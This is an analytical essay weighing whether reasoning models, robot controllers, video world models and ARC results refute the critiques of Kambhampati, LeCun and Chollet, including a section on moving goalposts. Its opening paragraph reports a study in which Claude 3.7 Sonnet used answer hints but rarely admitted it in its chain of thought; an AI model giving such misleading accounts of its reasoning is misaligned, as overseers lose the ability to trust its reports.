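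A chain of thought can contain useful results and still give a misleading account of how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. Kambhampati is therefore right that people shouldn't read this text as a transcript of the model's reasoning. Whether he is also right that the text isn't thinking depends on the definition of thinking. If it includes working out results that later steps rely on, the models do some of it in text. A plan's validity doesn't depend on the chain of thought, because the validator checks only the plan.

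### LeCun: the limit moves to the physical world

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), builds world models and has raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. In 2023 he had listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among their weaknesses. Code and mathematical proofs are also sequences of symbols, so his current view allows for success in coding and mathematics, where models have improved most.

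LeCun gave a fuller account in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said he had been surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, but he still thought language models lacked a proper way to search for a solution. He said some systems do search, by having a language model write many candidate answers and a separate network choose the best. He called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

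He still wants the search to take place over abstract representations instead of tokens. His example of a good representation comes from astronomy. If you assume the Earth stands still, it is hard to explain why some planets occasionally seem to move backwards. Once you put the Sun at the center, you can see that the Earth is overtaking them.

His account of language models has two problems. R1 doesn't fit his description of a reasoning system, since it can answer a question without a second network choosing among candidates. A model can also search within a single piece of text, by trying an approach, rejecting it and going back. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model to do this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model was 25% more accurate when trained on written searches, including their dead ends, than when trained only on the best solutions.

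LeCun also claims that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may meet. This is too strong, because Astra learned hidden games whose rules it had never seen. LeCun may still be right that searching through abstract representations would be faster or more reliable. That would make language models inefficient planners, a much weaker criticism than the one he made in 2023.

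In October 2026 he told Fortune that recent incidents involving AI agents resulted from poor human oversight and system design (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

### Robots and driving

In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, reported by The Decoder, LeCun repeated his argument from 2022 that token prediction suits text but not video, where the possibilities are endless. He added that no robot could yet clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. Brown compared training a language model to evolution, in which a simple rule eventually produced very complex organisms.

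Engineers can get around a similar problem with a robot's movements by dividing them into small steps. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each part of a robot arm's movement take one of 256 values, which the model wrote as tokens, as it would write words. The model had learned from text and pictures on the web as well as from robots. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could recognise new objects and follow new kinds of instruction, but didn't learn new movements from its web training. RT-2 came out in the same month as LeCun's MIT slides, so an autoregressive model could already control a physical machine at that time, though only in short, simple tasks.

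Later robots often combine the two approaches. In *π0.5* (2025), robots from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training. The model first writes the next small job in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates a continuous movement without dividing it into tokens. That same year the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. LeCun's example was already becoming less convincing, although a company's video of one task doesn't show how often the robot fails.

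Driving is the clearest success for machines in the physical world. By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This is weak evidence about language models, though, because the cars also depend on laser sensors, radar, detailed maps and software made for driving. Waymo's research model EMMA (Hwang et al., 2024) is a better test, because it is built from Gemini, takes in camera images and writes the car's future positions as text. It predicted the paths of human drivers very well on recorded journeys, but these are easier than real ones because the model doesn't have to deal with the results of its own steering. EMMA also could process only a few images at a time, couldn't use laser or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power.

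The case for LeCun's doubts about predicting video has weakened as well. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) generates a scene that a user can move around in and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. It produces 24 frames a second, one at a time, basing each on the earlier frames and the user's actions. But realistic video can be physically wrong. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues tested several earlier video models and found that how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well it predicted real physical events.

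Some evidence also supports LeCun's alternative. Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. Given a picture of the goal, the system moved objects using the planning loop LeCun had proposed in 2022. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time, so the loop can work with very little robot data. However, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals for this task, so the system wasn't yet planning at several levels of detail.

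These results all date from 2025 or earlier, so they show the least that such systems can do now. They refute the claim that predicting tokens cannot work at all in a continuous world. LeCun's view that another kind of model will work better there is still plausible, since the most capable robots already generate their movements in other ways.

### Whether a reasoning model is still a language model

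Not everyone accepted that reasoning models were a new kind of system. When OpenAI announced o3, Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from doing more of it. DeepSeek's models let outsiders check such descriptions. R1 has the same architecture as V3 and also writes one token at a time, but it was trained differently and writes more before it answers.

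LeCun's argument that errors accumulate concerned the loop in which a model generates text. R1 uses the same loop, so its ability to correct some of its mistakes counts directly against the argument. R1 differs in its training, which LeCun had said would not be enough, so calling it a different kind of system does not answer this objection.

The objection that the network does a fixed amount of computation applies to each token, but not to the whole answer of a model that can write more tokens for a harder problem. Palod's mazes suggest, though, that the number of tokens doesn't always match the difficulty. After o3's result, Chollet wrote that "architecture is everything". R1 is a counterexample if he meant the design of the network, but he was closer to the truth if he meant the whole method of solving a problem, including the chain of thought.

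Claims about training are harder to judge. Chollet said that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more computing power into GPT-4, and Kambhampati said that GPT-4 mostly retrieved its plans. Reasoning models don't refute either claim, and they provide some support, because developers had to change how they trained models to make progress.

But DeepSeek also made smaller reasoning models without any reinforcement learning. It trained ordinary open models to predict the text of about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had generated. One of these, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. This model is autoregressive in both its training and its output. Kambhampati could reply that it learned from the checker indirectly, through R1's text, and he would probably be right. Even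 so, the limit can't have been next-token prediction itself. Much of it must have come from the text that models were trained to imitate, and from expecting them to answer at once.

A success that depends on other software can't refute a claim about a model working alone. Frieder, for example, concluded that his system's high ARC scores came from many choices in its design, use and training, with no "silver bullet". The critics can't dismiss R1's mathematics or Gemini's plans on those grounds, because those models had no tools and nothing outside them chose among their answers.

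### The charge of moving the goalposts

Many people saw these changes of position as a way to avoid admitting defeat. After o3, some readers complained that Chollet had praised it as a breakthrough and reclassified it instead of saying he had been wrong about language models. After Astra, intenex argued that a model with a nearly perfect score on the best-known test of progress towards AGI was "effectively AGI", particularly since ARC Prize had already made the test harder several times.

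ARC Prize has a good answer about AGI. In its December 2024 announcement, it called the puzzles a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI", and mentioned that a second version had been in preparation since 2022. In March 2026, when models were still scoring below 1% on the games, Chollet said that even a near-perfect score would not show human-level intelligence. He said the games would require the right ingredients, but on a very small scale, since a player learns for a few minutes and a person learns for decades. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Creating a new test for the remaining gap is consistent with that definition.

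This answer doesn't cover the claim that language models can't adapt to new tasks. If a model stops counting as a language model whenever it succeeds, no result could refute the claim. ARC Prize described o1 as curve-fitting in September 2024, and in December Chollet said the o series had overcome the old limit. o3's score was new, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize had shown that its basic design was new. Still, Chollet had for years recommended combining networks with search, so he had a reason to distinguish o3 from earlier language models, even if DeepSeek's work later made that distinction less convincing.

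Chollet has also accused developers of training models specifically for his tests. According to a post quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing power in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, which he called "preemptive brute forcing". The quoted passage contains no evidence for the figure. If he was right, a new test was reasonable, because the old one no longer measured what he had designed it to measure. But if a critic can dismiss every success by suspecting special training, no result can prove him wrong. He did better in February 2026, when he predicted that scores on the games would rise quickly if the large laboratories began to target them.

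The charge is less fair to Kambhampati, who changed his explanation but whose group gave o1 the same problems as GPT-4 and reported the improvement within a week. LeCun didn't invent the physical limit to escape bad results either, but he shifted his emphasis to it as his claims about planning in text became harder to defend, and he didn't clearly withdraw those claims. In September 2025 his slides still described the accumulation of errors as unfixable without a redesign.

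A bet settles such arguments better, because both sides agree on the task and the date in advance. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would complete most of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But several of the tasks require work good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, so a model could fail them and still plan, correct itself and adapt as well as most people.
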